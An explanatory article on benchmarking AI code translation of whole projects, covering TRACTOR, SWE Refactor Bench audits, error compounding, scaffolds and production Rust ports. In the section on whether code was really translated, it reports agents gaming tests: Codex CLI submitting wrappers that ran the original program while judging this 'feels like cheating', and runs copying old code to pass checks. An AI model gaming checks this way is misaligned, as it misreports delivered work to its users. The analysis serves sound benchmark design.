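Passing many unit tests may not show that a program works as a whole. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes how a team at JP Morgan Chase used a language model to translate Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, from Rust to Python. The Python version passed 2,621 unit tests modelled on the Rust ones. The team then tried it on Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 tasks for an agent to complete in a terminal, such as compiling software or training a model. The original solved 47.5% of the tasks, while the Python version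 solved none on its first run.

The adapter that connected the port to the benchmark caused the 0% result. It used a simple link between a language model and a terminal, bypassing the port's own agent runner, which selects tools and carries out the steps. Much of the translated code therefore never ran, so the result is poor evidence that the model translated it badly. It does show that unit tests can pass before anyone has tried the program in the form that users would run.

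The next bugs are better evidence about the translation. With the full runner in place, the port scored 31.3%. It requested a tool from OpenAI's service in a format that the service rejected, so every request fell back to a different interface. Fixing this raised the score to 35.0%. Installing the port had also interfered with Python packages that some tasks needed, and a search tool was missing. Fixing both problems raised it to 45.0%. None of these faults had caused a unit test to fail.

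After a later fix, the port scored 42.5% in a complete rerun, solving four fewer tasks than the original. That difference is small for programs that rely on a language model and can behave differently from run to run. On 80 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the port solved 59, three more than the original.

Two programs can get similar scores and still behave differently. On Terminal-Bench, the original and the port both solved the same 25 tasks, but the port also solved nine that the original didn't. An end-to-end benchmark is good for detecting that something is broken, but too coarse to establish that two programs are equivalent.

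### TRACTOR: testing executables and libraries

TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) is a research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. MIT Lincoln Laboratory develops and runs its benchmark, which Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) describe in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*. By September 2026, the laboratory had released two "batteries" of small programs and three larger milestone projects.

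| Part | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Battery 01 | 150 programs | Features that Rust can express easily, such as arrays, error codes and global variables |
| Battery 02 | 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines | Harder features, such as memory that the program requests as it runs, shared data and function pointers |
| Project 00 | Small library | Perlin noise, used to generate natural-looking patterns |
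| Project 01 | Larger library | SPHINCS+, a system for digital signatures |
| Project 02 | About 100,000 lines | A modified version of libgit2, which provides the functions of Git |

The benchmark tests the original program and its translation through the same interface, using files called test vectors. If `half` were a complete program, one vector might give `-7` as the input and list `-4` as the expected output, along with an empty error message and a return code of 0. The laboratory first runs the vectors on the C program to confirm that they match its behaviour. A newer format can also compare the files that a program creates, changes or deletes. The translation systems receive the C code and its build files, but not the vectors.

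The benchmark has different rules for how Rust executables and libraries are structured. An executable only has to match the external behaviour of the C program, so the translator can redesign everything inside it. A library has to keep the names and signatures of its C functions. This makes good Rust design harder, but it lets other C programs use the new library without changes, which a team needs to replace a large system piece by piece.

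Any comparison with C also needs a rule for undefined behaviour, meaning operations for which the C standard sets no result, such as reading past the end of an array. The same program may then print different results with different compilers. Okhravi and colleagues treat the output of the compiled C program on their test system as correct, a rule they summarise as "C means what LLVM does" (LLVM is the compiler software they use). Hassnain instead accepts any Rust result if the C behaviour is undefined.

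The two rules have much the same effect on scores, because TRACTOR's automatic scoring currently skips test vectors known to trigger undefined behaviour. But many security attacks exploit these cases. A Rust program that stops with an error instead of reading invalid memory has changed the original's behaviour, and most teams moving to Rust would want that change. Okhravi and colleagues assess such cases separately and informally. They consider silent changes the most dangerous outcome and leave open whether preserving the behaviour or reporting an error is better. A high correctness score therefore doesn't show how a translation handles the inputs that often motivate a move to Rust.

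### Results from TRACTOR

Farrukh and colleagues quote the programme's first evaluation report, which covers six research teams on Battery 01. The teams translated an average of 82.2% of the programs correctly, with a range from 48.0% to 98.7%.

Farrukh and colleagues also ran ORBIT on 13 of the hardest programs, which at least two of the six teams had failed. It translated four of five executables and five of eight libraries. Some failures came from replacing C library functions with Rust functions that only look equivalent. For example, C's `pow` uses 64-bit numbers, but ORBIT replaced it with a Rust function that uses 32 bits and gives slightly different answers. In another program, C's `fputs` stops printing at the first zero byte, but its Rust replacement prints everything. Like the mistake in `half`, these errors show up on only a few inputs.

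Arvinte and Cornelius published Intel's own results on Battery 02. Their system, IDEAS, translates one function or type at a time. The table compares a single attempt with a version that tried again based on results from expert-written tests.

| Model | Tests passed, single attempt | Projects completed | Tests passed, with feedback | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.8% | 63 of 80 | 92.1% | 70 of 80 |
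| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 73 of 80 | 99.4% | 75 of 80 |

The single-attempt figures are more informative, because a system that sees test results can adjust its code to those particular tests. Claude's single attempts passed 99% of the tests, but 7 of the 80 projects had at least one failure. These scores are high for programs designed to be awkward to express in Rust, although the projects are small and the tests check only defined behaviour.

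### Memory safety, readable code and speed

Teams want more from a translation than correct behaviour. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* aims for code of the same quality and style as a skilled Rust developer would write. Quality and style can vary independently of correctness.

Arvinte and Cornelius used Claude Opus 4.6 to translate a command-line program based on libgit2, with about 112,000 lines of C, and deliberately ignored its tests. The Rust version compiled and had no unsafe blocks. Its help command worked, but other commands, including `git blame`, crashed immediately. One cause was a comparison of two memory addresses where the program should have compared the data stored there. Both comparisons are safe in Rust, so the compiler accepted the code. With another model's help, a developer got `git blame` to match the original exactly on a large repository. The repair took eight hours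 of work and $6.50 in model costs.

Safety is also hard to measure. Counting the lines inside unsafe blocks can overstate how much code is unsafe, because a block can contain many harmless lines. Okhravi and colleagues instead count the operations that need unsafe mode, such as following a raw pointer. Even this count can mislead. In one team's translation of a library, an unsafe wrapper was supposed to call a safe function but did all the work instead of calling it.

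The laboratory uses both automatic tools and human reviewers to judge whether code is idiomatic, meaning that it follows the normal habits of Rust programmers. The main tool is Clippy, which warns about questionable Rust code. But a translator can switch off Clippy's warnings for an entire project, and the automatic score doesn't show whether this happened or the code contains a justified exception. The reviewers therefore read the code and rate it from 1 to 5 on six aspects, including error handling, project structure and documentation. Their ratings are more meaningful, but they take longer to produce and are more subjective.

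Improving one quality of translated code can damage another. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) compares automatic translations of GNU coreutils, a set of standard command-line programs, with a human translation. Newer methods removed some unsafe and unidiomatic code, but they often introduced new risks of crashes, slower code and problems with running several tasks at once.

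Speed needs separate tests because a slow program can produce correct output. TRACTOR measures the running time and memory use of the translated programs, as well as how many lines of C a system can translate per hour.

In *Where Does the Performance Go?*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence on lost speed. They translated 20 real C projects with C2Rust, the rule-based tool, and timed 19 operations, such as compressing a file, in the eight projects they analysed first. The Rust version was more than 3% slower than the C on 12 of these operations, and 62.2% slower in the worst case. The causes included extra checks on array positions and optimisations that the compiler could apply to the C but not to the Rust.

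These slowdowns come from a tool that copies the structure of C very closely, so they don't show how fast a language model's translation would be. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to fix the slowdowns, giving it rules based on the causes they had found. They kept a change only if the program still gave the right output and ran faster. On the other 12 projects, this sped up 40 of 41 operations, and 18 became faster than the original C. The coding agent Codex also tried to speed up the same programs, but its changes caused wrong output on four operations.

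## Whether the code was really translated

All the usual ways of checking a translation compare its behaviour with the original program's. They can't show that anyone translated the code, for these reasons:

1. A translation test takes its expected result from the original program.
2. The original therefore passes every valid test.
3. A submission that keeps the original code and simply runs it passes every test too, although it translates nothing.
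4. More tests don't help, because the original has to pass each new one as well.

*SWE Refactor Bench* points out that its own tests give full marks to an unchanged program, because its designers accept a task only if the original program gets a perfect score when compared with itself. This check confirms that the tests are valid.

Benchmarks for fixing bugs or adding features don't have this problem, because at least one test fails until someone does the work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) calibrated 100 such tasks so that an untouched project scores 0 and a reference solution scores 1. Tests of preserved behaviour can't score an untouched project 0, because that project is the reference.

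The argument applies only to tests of behaviour, so a benchmark can avoid the problem by also examining the code or what the compiler produces from it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this with a very simple check in *MigrationBench*, where the task is to upgrade projects from Java 8 to Java 17. Because a project could pass its tests on Java 17 while still compiling to the old format, they read the version number that the compiler writes into each compiled file, which is 52 for Java 8 and 61 for Java 17. *SWE Refactor Bench* overlooks this check and treats MigrationBench as testing only behaviour.

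A change of language is harder to check automatically. Software can confirm that a project contains Rust and compiles no C, but it can't easily determine whether the Rust code performs the program's functions.

### Why the problem appears with whole projects

A model can rarely pass a single-function task without translating the code. If it returns Python when asked for Java, the code doesn't compile. Copying the source can work only when the languages overlap, as with simple C functions that are also valid C++.

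A coding agent with a whole project has more options. In RepoMod-Bench, it receives the complete source project and working compilers or interpreters for both languages. There is a good reason to supply these, because the agent can run the original and compare results. But it could also submit this "translation" of the Python program that reads a number and halves it:

```java
public class Main {
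    public static void main(String[] args) throws Exception {
        Process p = new ProcessBuilder("python3", "half.py")
            .inheritIO().start();
        System.exit(p.waitFor());
    }
}
```

This Java program starts the Python program and passes its input and output through. It correctly prints `-4` for `-7`. It also handles numbers too large for an `int`, which crash the genuine Java translation shown earlier.

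A tester could make this wrapper fail by removing the Python files and interpreter before running the tests. A similar check is harder for C-to-Rust translation, because Rust normally relies on C tools to link its programs. Removing the original files and tools also wouldn't stop an agent from downloading someone else's port of the program.

Li and colleagues found both kinds of shortcut in a preliminary experiment with ten projects. Their instructions asked for an implementation in the target language with identical behaviour, but didn't forbid wrappers. Codex CLI passed 99.5% of the tests but translated only three projects. In five others it wrote a program that ran the original, and in the remaining two it used an outside library or copied in an existing project. Claude Code attempted a real translation of nine projects and used an outside library for the tenth. Its pass rate was lower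 because its translations had bugs.

In its reasoning log for `jq`, a program for processing JSON, Codex judged an identical translation unrealistic and noted that running the existing program "feels like cheating". It then decided that a wrapper would still meet the requirements, which was at least arguable under its instructions.

Li and colleagues then banned agents from running or calling the original program and from using libraries that provide its main functions. They also told agents that a partial translation was worth more than a wrapper that passed every test. They report that these changes eliminated the shortcuts, and the scores in their main experiment come from runs under the new rules.

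A rule in the instructions may not last through a long run, so someone still has to inspect the result. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rebuild programs from scratch and found that an agent's first summary of its own work omits, on average, about one of three anti-cheating rules.

### The design of SWE Refactor Bench

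*SWE Refactor Bench*, released in August 2026, makes that inspection part of the score. It has 20 tasks based on real open-source projects, which range from 803 to 358,006 lines. Only seven of the tasks are code translation in the usual sense. The others change something else:

- Seven replace a framework, the library around which an application is organised. One task moves a web application's interface from Vue to React.
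- Three move a program to a different platform. In one, the database SQLite has to run on WebAssembly instead of an ordinary operating system.
- Three replace the tools that build the project, such as Maven with Gradle.

The agent receives the original project, the tools for both the old and the new version, and written requirements. It has a time limit of 6 to 30 hours, depending on the task, and works offline, so it can't download an existing port. The designers also removed the project's version history in case it described an earlier migration.

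The score depends on three stages:

1. Migration Audit. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new code and answers 5 to 10 questions about the task, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times and the majority decides. It has to cite evidence for a failure, and one failed question gives the submission a score of zero.
2. Behavioural Tests. The submission has to match outputs recorded from the original program. There are 130,118 of these checks across the 20 tasks, and one failure again means a score of zero.
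3. Agentic Verification. Six coding agents, called verifiers, each have an hour to find a difference that the fixed checks missed. A verifier's opinion doesn't count. It has to supply a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version, and the result has to be repeatable.

If a submission gets through the first two stages and s of the six verifiers find no difference, its score is

S = 0.4 + 0.6 × s/6

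If four verifiers find nothing, for example, the score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.8, or 80 out of 100. A submission is "accepted" only if all six find nothing, which gives it 100.

### What happened in 520 runs

The researchers tested eight models at various reasoning effort settings, for a total of 26 configurations. They ran each configuration once on every task.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed the audit and at least one fixed check | 150 |
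| Failed the audit but passed every fixed check | 30 |
| Passed the audit but failed at least one fixed check | 252 |
| Passed both, but a verifier found a difference | 60 |
| Accepted | 28 |

5.4% of the runs were successful by this standard, and 13 of the 20 tasks had no accepted solution from any configuration. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest reasoning setting, scored 47.0 out of 100 (9.4 points over 20 runs). Five runs were accepted and scored 1 each, another six reached the verifiers and scored 4.4 in total, and the other nine scored zero.

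These results are a few months old, and developers have since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Results also varied by type of task. In the table, each percentage covers only the runs that had passed the stage before.

| Type of task | Runs | Passed the audit | Passed every fixed check | Passed all six verifiers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 78 | 80.8% | 54.0% | 17.6% | 31.4 |
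| Platform | 78 | 57.7% | 37.8% | 23.5% | 17.2 |
| Framework | 182 | 72.5% | 18.9% | 56.0% | 12.0 |
| Language | 182 | 54.9% | 12.0% | 33.3% | 5.6 |

The gap between build tools and languages is expected. An agent that replaces Maven with Gradle can keep most of the program's behaviour by leaving nearly all the Java code alone, whereas changing the language means reproducing all of that behaviour. The build-tool average is only a rough guide, though, because it comes from three tasks, which averaged 4.2, 25.4 and 64.6.

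The seven language tasks are the part most relevant to code translation. Each had 26 runs.

| Project | Languages | Lines | Passed the audit | Passed every fixed check | Accepted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sqlparse` | Python to Go | 4,393 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `JSONata` | JavaScript to TypeScript | 9,247 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 11.5 |
| `acorn` | JavaScript to Rust | 9,571 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
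| `go-yaml` | Go to Zig | 11,967 | 18 | 4 | 1 | 12.7 |
| `cmark` | C to Rust | 22,619 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| `zlib` | C to Java | 22,732 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 12.7 |
| `jsonnet` | C++ to C# | 39,842 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 2.3 |

Three of the four accepted translations were from JavaScript to TypeScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with types added, so an agent can keep much of the original code. In the other six tasks, only one of 156 runs was accepted. Project size doesn't explain the differences in score, since the smallest project scored zero and `zlib`, one of the largest, tied for the best.

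### The 30 runs that kept the behaviour

Thirty runs passed every fixed check but failed the audit, and would have received full marks if scored on tests alone. They came from seven of the eight models, so the problem isn't limited to one developer. The paper describes several ways to fail the audit. Two of them, copying the old code into a new file and writing a thin layer in the new language that calls the old code, preserve behaviour automatically.

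Nine of the 30 came from one task, which was to move a small file-upload server from one Go routing library to another. In that task, 22 of the 26 runs passed every fixed check, so it would have looked nearly solved without the audit, which only 13 passed.

Another five came from `cmark`, a library that converts Markdown into formats such as HTML. In these, the agents did rewrite the C in Rust. One submission, by Claude Opus 5, passed all 4,184 fixed checks and seven of the eight audit questions, including those on whether any C remained in the build. It failed the question on whether Rust was really the implementation because it had copied the C program's structure field by field, and the judge called it "the original transliterated into unsafe Rust".

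Here is a small example of the same problem. Both Rust functions add up a list of numbers, but the first copies a C programmer's approach line by line.

```rust
unsafe fn total(a: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    let mut sum = 0;
    let mut i = 0;
    while i < n {
        sum += *a.add(i);
        i += 1;
    }
    sum
}

fn total_safe(a: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    a.iter().sum()
}
```

The first function receives a memory address and a length, as in C. If the length is too large, the function reads past the end of the list, and the Rust compiler can't prevent this. The second receives a list that carries its own length. Both functions give the same result on every valid input, so a test of behaviour can't distinguish them.

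The first function counts as a translation under the ordinary definition of code translation, but whether a team should accept it as one depends on what the team wants. It is useless to a team that is moving to Rust for memory safety, and the audit is right to reject it for that purpose. It could still help a team that only wants to stop maintaining C and plans to improve the Rust later.

The paper describes all 30 runs as having skipped the migration, which is misleading for these five. Excluding them, only four of the 182 language runs passed every fixed check and failed the audit, two in the `jsonnet` task and two in `JSONata`. Passing the tests without translating was therefore rare in the language tasks, at least for agents with clear instructions. It was much more common in the preliminary RepoMod-Bench experiment, where the instructions did not rule it out.

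### From 99% to 100%

Most failures occurred because the agent changed the program's behaviour. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, 36% passed at least 99.9%, and 26% passed all of them.

Across the benchmark, 18 runs failed exactly one check, and different models often failed the same one. In the Vue-to-React task, four models passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks. The original site changes its home page address from `/` to `/#/`, but their versions didn't, which the researchers say would break existing links and bookmarks. In another task, five models built a Python package correctly except that its description was empty, so its page on PyPI, Python's package site, would be blank.

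Passing every fixed check didn't guarantee that a translation matched the original either. Verifiers found a difference in 60 of the 88 submissions that reached them, and half of the successful searches took 17 minutes or less. In the `go-yaml` task, for example, the original accepts a comma as the decimal separator in a time, such as `21:59:43,10`, but the Zig version treated the whole value as ordinary text. A person writing tests in advance would probably not think to test this.

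The number of accepted submissions also depends on which verifiers check them. The two verifiers that used Claude Opus 5 found a difference in about 55% of submissions, compared with 22% to 26% for the other four. Without those two, the benchmark would have accepted 46 submissions instead of 28. Stronger verifiers would presumably accept fewer, so later scores are comparable with these only if the verifiers stay the same.

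### How reliable is the audit?

Because a language model can make mistakes when auditing translations, two software engineering researchers from outside the project also judged 156 runs from six tasks, without seeing the model's verdicts. The model's verdicts matched theirs on 140 runs (89.7%) and were stricter on 14 of the other 16.

These mistakes had little effect on the results. By the human standard, the model wrongly rejected 14 submissions, but 12 of them would have failed the fixed checks anyway. It wrongly passed two others, and neither was accepted.

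The people and the model used the same questions, though, so their agreement doesn't show whether those questions are right. In the `cmark` task, they agreed on 25 of 26 runs, which suggests that the model applied the rule against line-by-line copies much as a person would. Someone who disagrees with the rule would still reject both verdicts. The sample also includes only two of the seven language tasks.

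Repeating each question was important because a submission has to pass every question, and occasional errors add up. The three answers agreed 96.3% of the time, but if one differing answer had been enough to fail a submission, 305 runs would have passed instead of 340.

### Is all-or-nothing scoring fair?

All-or-nothing scoring is reasonable for measuring whether an agent can deliver a replacement that nobody needs to repair, because other software depends on these projects. If a translated compression library gives one wrong answer in a thousand, its users can't just swap it in for the original.

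The score is a poor measure of how much work the agent saves. A submission with a missing package description scores zero, the same as an empty folder, even though a developer could probably fill in the description in minutes.

The rule is also stricter for tasks with more checks. An agent with an independent 99.99% chance of passing each check would pass all 2,608 checks for `jsonnet` about 77% of the time, but all 16,039 for `acorn` about 20% of the time. Real failures tend to come in groups, so these figures exaggerate the effect. Still, the number of checks depends on how much of a program's behaviour is easy to record, which has little to do with how hard the program is to translate.

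The scoring formula also has an odd jump. A submission that fails one of 21,769 fixed checks scores 0, while one that passes them all and then loses to all six verifiers scores 40, even though it may have more bugs.

An average pass rate avoids these problems and produces a very different ranking. The table shows each model at the setting where it got its best score.

| Model | Score | Accepted runs (of 20) | Average share of fixed checks passed | Rank by score | Rank by checks passed |
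|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0 | 5 | 92.8% | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.5 | 4 | 84.1% | 2 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 19.5 | 2 | 93.9% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 1 | 73.9% | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10.5 | 0 | 89.1% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 10.0 | 2 | 74.7% | 6 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.0 | 0 | 90.7% | 7 | 3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 6.5 | 0 | 85.2% | 8 | 5 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash rises from seventh to third, and GPT-5.6 Sol falls from second to sixth. DeepSeek's submissions were usually close to correct but almost never perfect, while GPT-5.6 Sol's were more often either perfect or badly wrong. A team that plans to review and repair the code might reasonably prefer DeepSeek, which also cost $4.30 per task at this setting, versus $143.50 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

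But the average pass rate includes submissions that failed the audit, so a model could still raise its average by leaving the old code in place. A fairer measure would give zero to submissions that fail the audit and give the rest partial credit for the checks they pass.

Small differences in the main score aren't reliable, because each configuration attempted each task only once and one accepted run is worth five points. Claude Opus 5 scored 47.0 at its second-highest reasoning setting and 31.0 at its highest, while its average pass rate fell only from 92.8% to 91.9%.

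## What a score says about the model

A model can translate nearly every isolated function correctly and still fail on most whole projects. Part of the explanation is compounding, as with the AlphaTrans tests that each ran many methods. The average project in the first version of RepoTransBench has 34 functions. If each one has an independent probability p of being right, and a single wrong function spoils the project, then

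P(project is right) = p^34

With p = 0.95, the model gets 17% of such projects right. With p = 0.99, it gets 71%.

| Chance that each function is right | 8 functions | 34 functions | 60 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 51% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 66% | 17% | 5% |
| 99% | 92% | 71% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 94% |

A low repository score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model has a weakness that function-level tests missed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated 7.33% of the RepoTransBench projects correctly at the first attempt. A model that got 92.6% of functions right, about what DeepSeek-R1 scored on TransCoder's cleaned test set, would reach the same score through compounding alone. But compounding can't fully explain Claude's score, because most of its attempts didn't build, and a faulty `pom.xml` can cause that even if every function is right.

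The table also shows why nearly saturated function benchmarks are a poor guide to projects. Scores of 96% and 99% look almost the same, and a few faulty tests can hide the difference. But if errors are independent, the chance of translating 34 functions without a mistake is 25% at the lower score and 71% at the higher one.

A model's score depends on the spread of project sizes too. A benchmark with equal numbers of 8-function and 60-function projects also averages 34 functions per project, but a model with p = 0.95 would translate 35% of the projects correctly, twice its score if every project had 34 functions.

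### When errors aren't independent

A model that translates 95% of functions correctly can get very different numbers of whole projects right, depending on where its errors fall. Suppose it translates 100 projects of 34 functions each and gets 170 functions wrong. If the errors fall at random, about 17 projects are entirely right, but if they are all in the same five projects, 95 are.

Real errors cluster, as the evaluation of RECODEAGENT shows. Ibrahimzada and colleagues called each translated function with the same inputs as the original and compared the results. They also ran the projects' own tests on the same translations. The table covers four Java projects translated into Python. Its last column gives the share of tests that would pass if errors were independent and each test ran 27 methods, the average in the AlphaTrans study.

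| System | Functions right when checked singly | Tests passed | Tests passed if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTrans | 56% | 16% | Under 0.0001% |
| RECODEAGENT | 97% | 91% | 40% |

Both systems passed far more tests than the formula predicts. Clustering is one reason, and weak tests are another. In a Go project called `nameparts`, one test gives `Parse` the input "I am a Popsicle" and checks only that the function doesn't crash. One translation passed this test even though it got the full name wrong.

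The formula also gives every function equal weight, though some matter more than others. AlphaTrans translated 196 of 257 functions in Commons CLI correctly, but its Python version of the class `CommandLine` raised an error whenever code tried to create a `CommandLine` object directly. Most of the test classes need that class. Only 66 of the 381 tests ran, and 35 passed.

Other errors are mismatches between functions, which can't occur in an isolated task. SWE-agent translated the C function `writechar` correctly into Rust, but some callers pass it a number and others a character. C allows both, but in Rust the mismatch stops the project from compiling. RustRepoTrans is further evidence that such dependencies are hard in themselves. Its tasks are single functions, so compounding can't explain why models scored lower on them than on standalone programs.

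### An experiment that would separate the causes

A tester could separate compounding from difficulty with dependencies by using the same functions under four conditions:

1. Alone: the model translates one function, and everything the function uses is in the same short file. For `can_pay`, this would include a simple `Account` type.
2. In place: the model translates one function for a finished, correct project in the target language. `can_pay` now has to use the existing Rust `Account` and its method `balance_cents`.
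3. Assembled: the tester puts all the functions from the second condition into one project and runs its tests.
4. Whole: the model translates the entire project and chooses its own names and types.

The third condition measures compounding without assuming that errors are independent, because it preserves any clustering in the model's errors. The tester would supply the build file throughout and allow the same number of attempts per function. The tests would have to use an interface that both designs share, such as the command line.

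Here are invented scores for three models. The first two rows give the share of correct functions, and the last two give the share of correct projects.

| Condition | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| In place | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Assembled | 30% | 6% | 30% |
| Whole | 28% | 5% | 5% |

Nearly all of Model A's drop in score comes from compounding errors. Model B has trouble using existing code. Model C can use existing code but has trouble designing a project and keeping to its own design. Models B and C would both score 96% and 5% on an ordinary pair of benchmarks, although they need different improvements.

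The AlphaTrans study came close to part of this design by checking both single methods and assembled projects. But it checked the projects with translated tests, so failures could come from faults in the tests as well as in the code.

### The model or the scaffold

A repository score also depends on the scaffold. The evaluation of RECODEAGENT helps isolate the scaffold's effect because every version below used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its 118 small projects cover four language pairs, including C to Rust and Java to Python.

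RECODEAGENT divides the work among four agents. The analyser studies the project, looks for equivalent libraries and writes a design. The planner lists the functions, chooses their new names, writes a skeleton and orders the work. The translator fills in the code and translates the tests. The validator runs those tests, writes more for functions they don't cover, and sends faults back to be repaired, for up to five rounds.

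| Version | Test pass rate |
|---|---|
| All four agents | 86.5% |
| No analyser | 63.8% |
| No planner | 61.2% |
| No validator | 56.2% |
| One agent with a short prompt | 25.3% |
| One agent with all the prompts joined together | 24.1% |

Someone who saw only the last two rows might conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.5 couldn't translate small projects. The agent in the last row received all of RECODEAGENT's instructions and still did badly, so RECODEAGENT's advantage must come from how it divides and checks the work. Without the analyser, for example, the other agents kept exploring the same code and used up their context windows.

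The three removals lower the score by a total of 78 percentage points, more than the 61 or 62 points between the full system and a single agent. The agents' contributions therefore overlap, and the table does not show a fixed share of the improvement for each agent.

Removing the validator hurt results the most, which is consistent with how errors compound across functions. Suppose a translator gets 95% of functions right, and a validator finds 90% of the errors and has them repaired. Then 99.5% of functions are right, and the chance that a 34-function project is entirely right rises from 17% to 84%, even though the model is no better at translating a function.

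Some of RECODEAGENT's advantage may come from doing more work. Each agent can run for up to 5,000 seconds at a time, and the repair rounds add further attempts. On the 100 C projects from CRUST-Bench, RECODEAGENT cost about $11 per project and got 89 projects to compile, while SWE-agent with the same model cost $4 per project and got 41 to compile. Ibrahimzada and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but differences of 60 points across 118 projects are too large for chance to explain.

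The 86.5% may be slightly too low. Commons CSV accounts for 57 of RECODEAGENT's failures, and at least one of those comes from a faulty test. The Java test passes two strings to a method, but its human-written Python translation passes a list.

The ORBIT and RepoMod-Bench experiments also showed that the same model can score differently in different scaffolds. A fair comparison of two models needs the same scaffold, budget and number of attempts for both. Even then, one model may suit that scaffold better, so it helps to repeat the comparison in a second scaffold.

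### Contamination of whole projects

Most repository benchmarks use open-source projects, so a model may have seen their source code, documentation and tests during training. Ibrahimzada and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's training data probably included their benchmark programs and that this may have inflated the results. Two of the programs, `heapq` and `colorsys`, are modules in Python's standard library. RECODEAGENT passed all 74 tests on the set of Python programs that includes these two, and an older system using the same model passed 69.

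Contamination can't easily explain the gap between RECODEAGENT and the single agents, because they all use the same model, along with any code it memorized. But contamination does make the 86.5% a less reliable forecast for a company's private code, which isn't in any model's training data.

The risk is greater when somebody has already published a port in the target language. One RepoMod-Bench task is to translate `jq` from C to Go. A public Go port called `gojq` already exists, and under the task settings, the agent must build a program with the same name, described as a "pure Go implementation of jq". Li and colleagues gave agents network access, so an agent could look up the port as well as remember parts of it, although the rules forbid copying it.

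However, the existence of an answer doesn't mean that a model can reproduce it. `jq` is one of the benchmark's large projects, none of which averaged above 37%. A model can memorise a whole ten-line function much more easily than a program of this size. Contamination may therefore inflate function scores more than repository scores, making the gap between them look wider than it is.

ParEval-Repo mostly avoids applications with public ports, and SWE Refactor Bench keeps its agents offline, but neither precaution removes the source project from a model's memory. As with `half`, changing the source slightly would help show whether a model translated from memory. In `jq`, for example, the `length` of `null` is 0, so a tester could make the C code return 1 and check whether the translation also returns 1.

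### Three production ports

In 2026, companies used AI to port three large systems that many people rely on. All of them moved to Rust.

| System | Size | Time | People's part | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, from Zig | 535,496 lines of Zig | 11 days until the team merged the new code | The founder directed about 50 automated workflows | The existing test suite, on six platforms |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime, from TypeScript | More than 800,000 lines of Rust | About 14.5 weeks | One lead engineer, with colleagues who reviewed the work | Automated tests and human review |
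| Anthropic's Messages API, from Python | The API's core request path | About a week for a first version, then months of checking | Engineers tested and reviewed the code | Comparison with the Python version |

The companies were reporting on their own products. Anthropic sells Claude, which wrote the new Messages API and much of the new Bun, and GitHub used Copilot to rewrite Copilot. They also chose what to publish, and a company that abandoned a port halfway would have little reason to announce it.

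**Bun** runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Bun, 2026) discloses that Anthropic bought the project in December 2025 and that its founder, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite. The team wanted to prevent memory errors, such as using memory after freeing it. It already ran its tests with a memory-error detector and fed Bun random inputs around the clock, but these bugs kept appearing.

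A Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), relays Sumner's figures. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One agent wrote code, two others looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimated that three developers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand. The old test suite passed in full before the merge, and the team didn't delete or skip any tests. People later found 19 regressions (things the port broke), and the developers say they have fixed them all. About 4% of the new code is inside unsafe blocks.

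The 11 days don't include everything needed for a release. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, notes that the $165,000 doesn't appear to cover the servers that kept testing the new code. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists missed release dates. On 17 August, three months after the merge, Sumner was still promising a stable version for the next day. By then Claude Code had been using the Rust version for some time, so the port worked well enough for at least one major product. The many other fixes in the release may also have contributed to the delay.

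**The Copilot runtime** manages sessions, tools and language model calls for GitHub's coding assistant. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, puts the new code at 800,000 lines. This figure counts the Rust produced by the migration, whereas Bun's counts the original Zig, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Agents wrote most of the code in GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime to Rust, using about $120,000 worth of tokens, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Stephen Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. No person read all of the Rust. Toub more carefully describes the port as done "primarily by a single developer, in only a few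 months" (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

The team replaced the program piece by piece while continuing to release new versions. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review before accepting. An interface called N-API let the remaining TypeScript and the new Rust call each other. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the Rust version ran three to six times as fast when run as a separate process.

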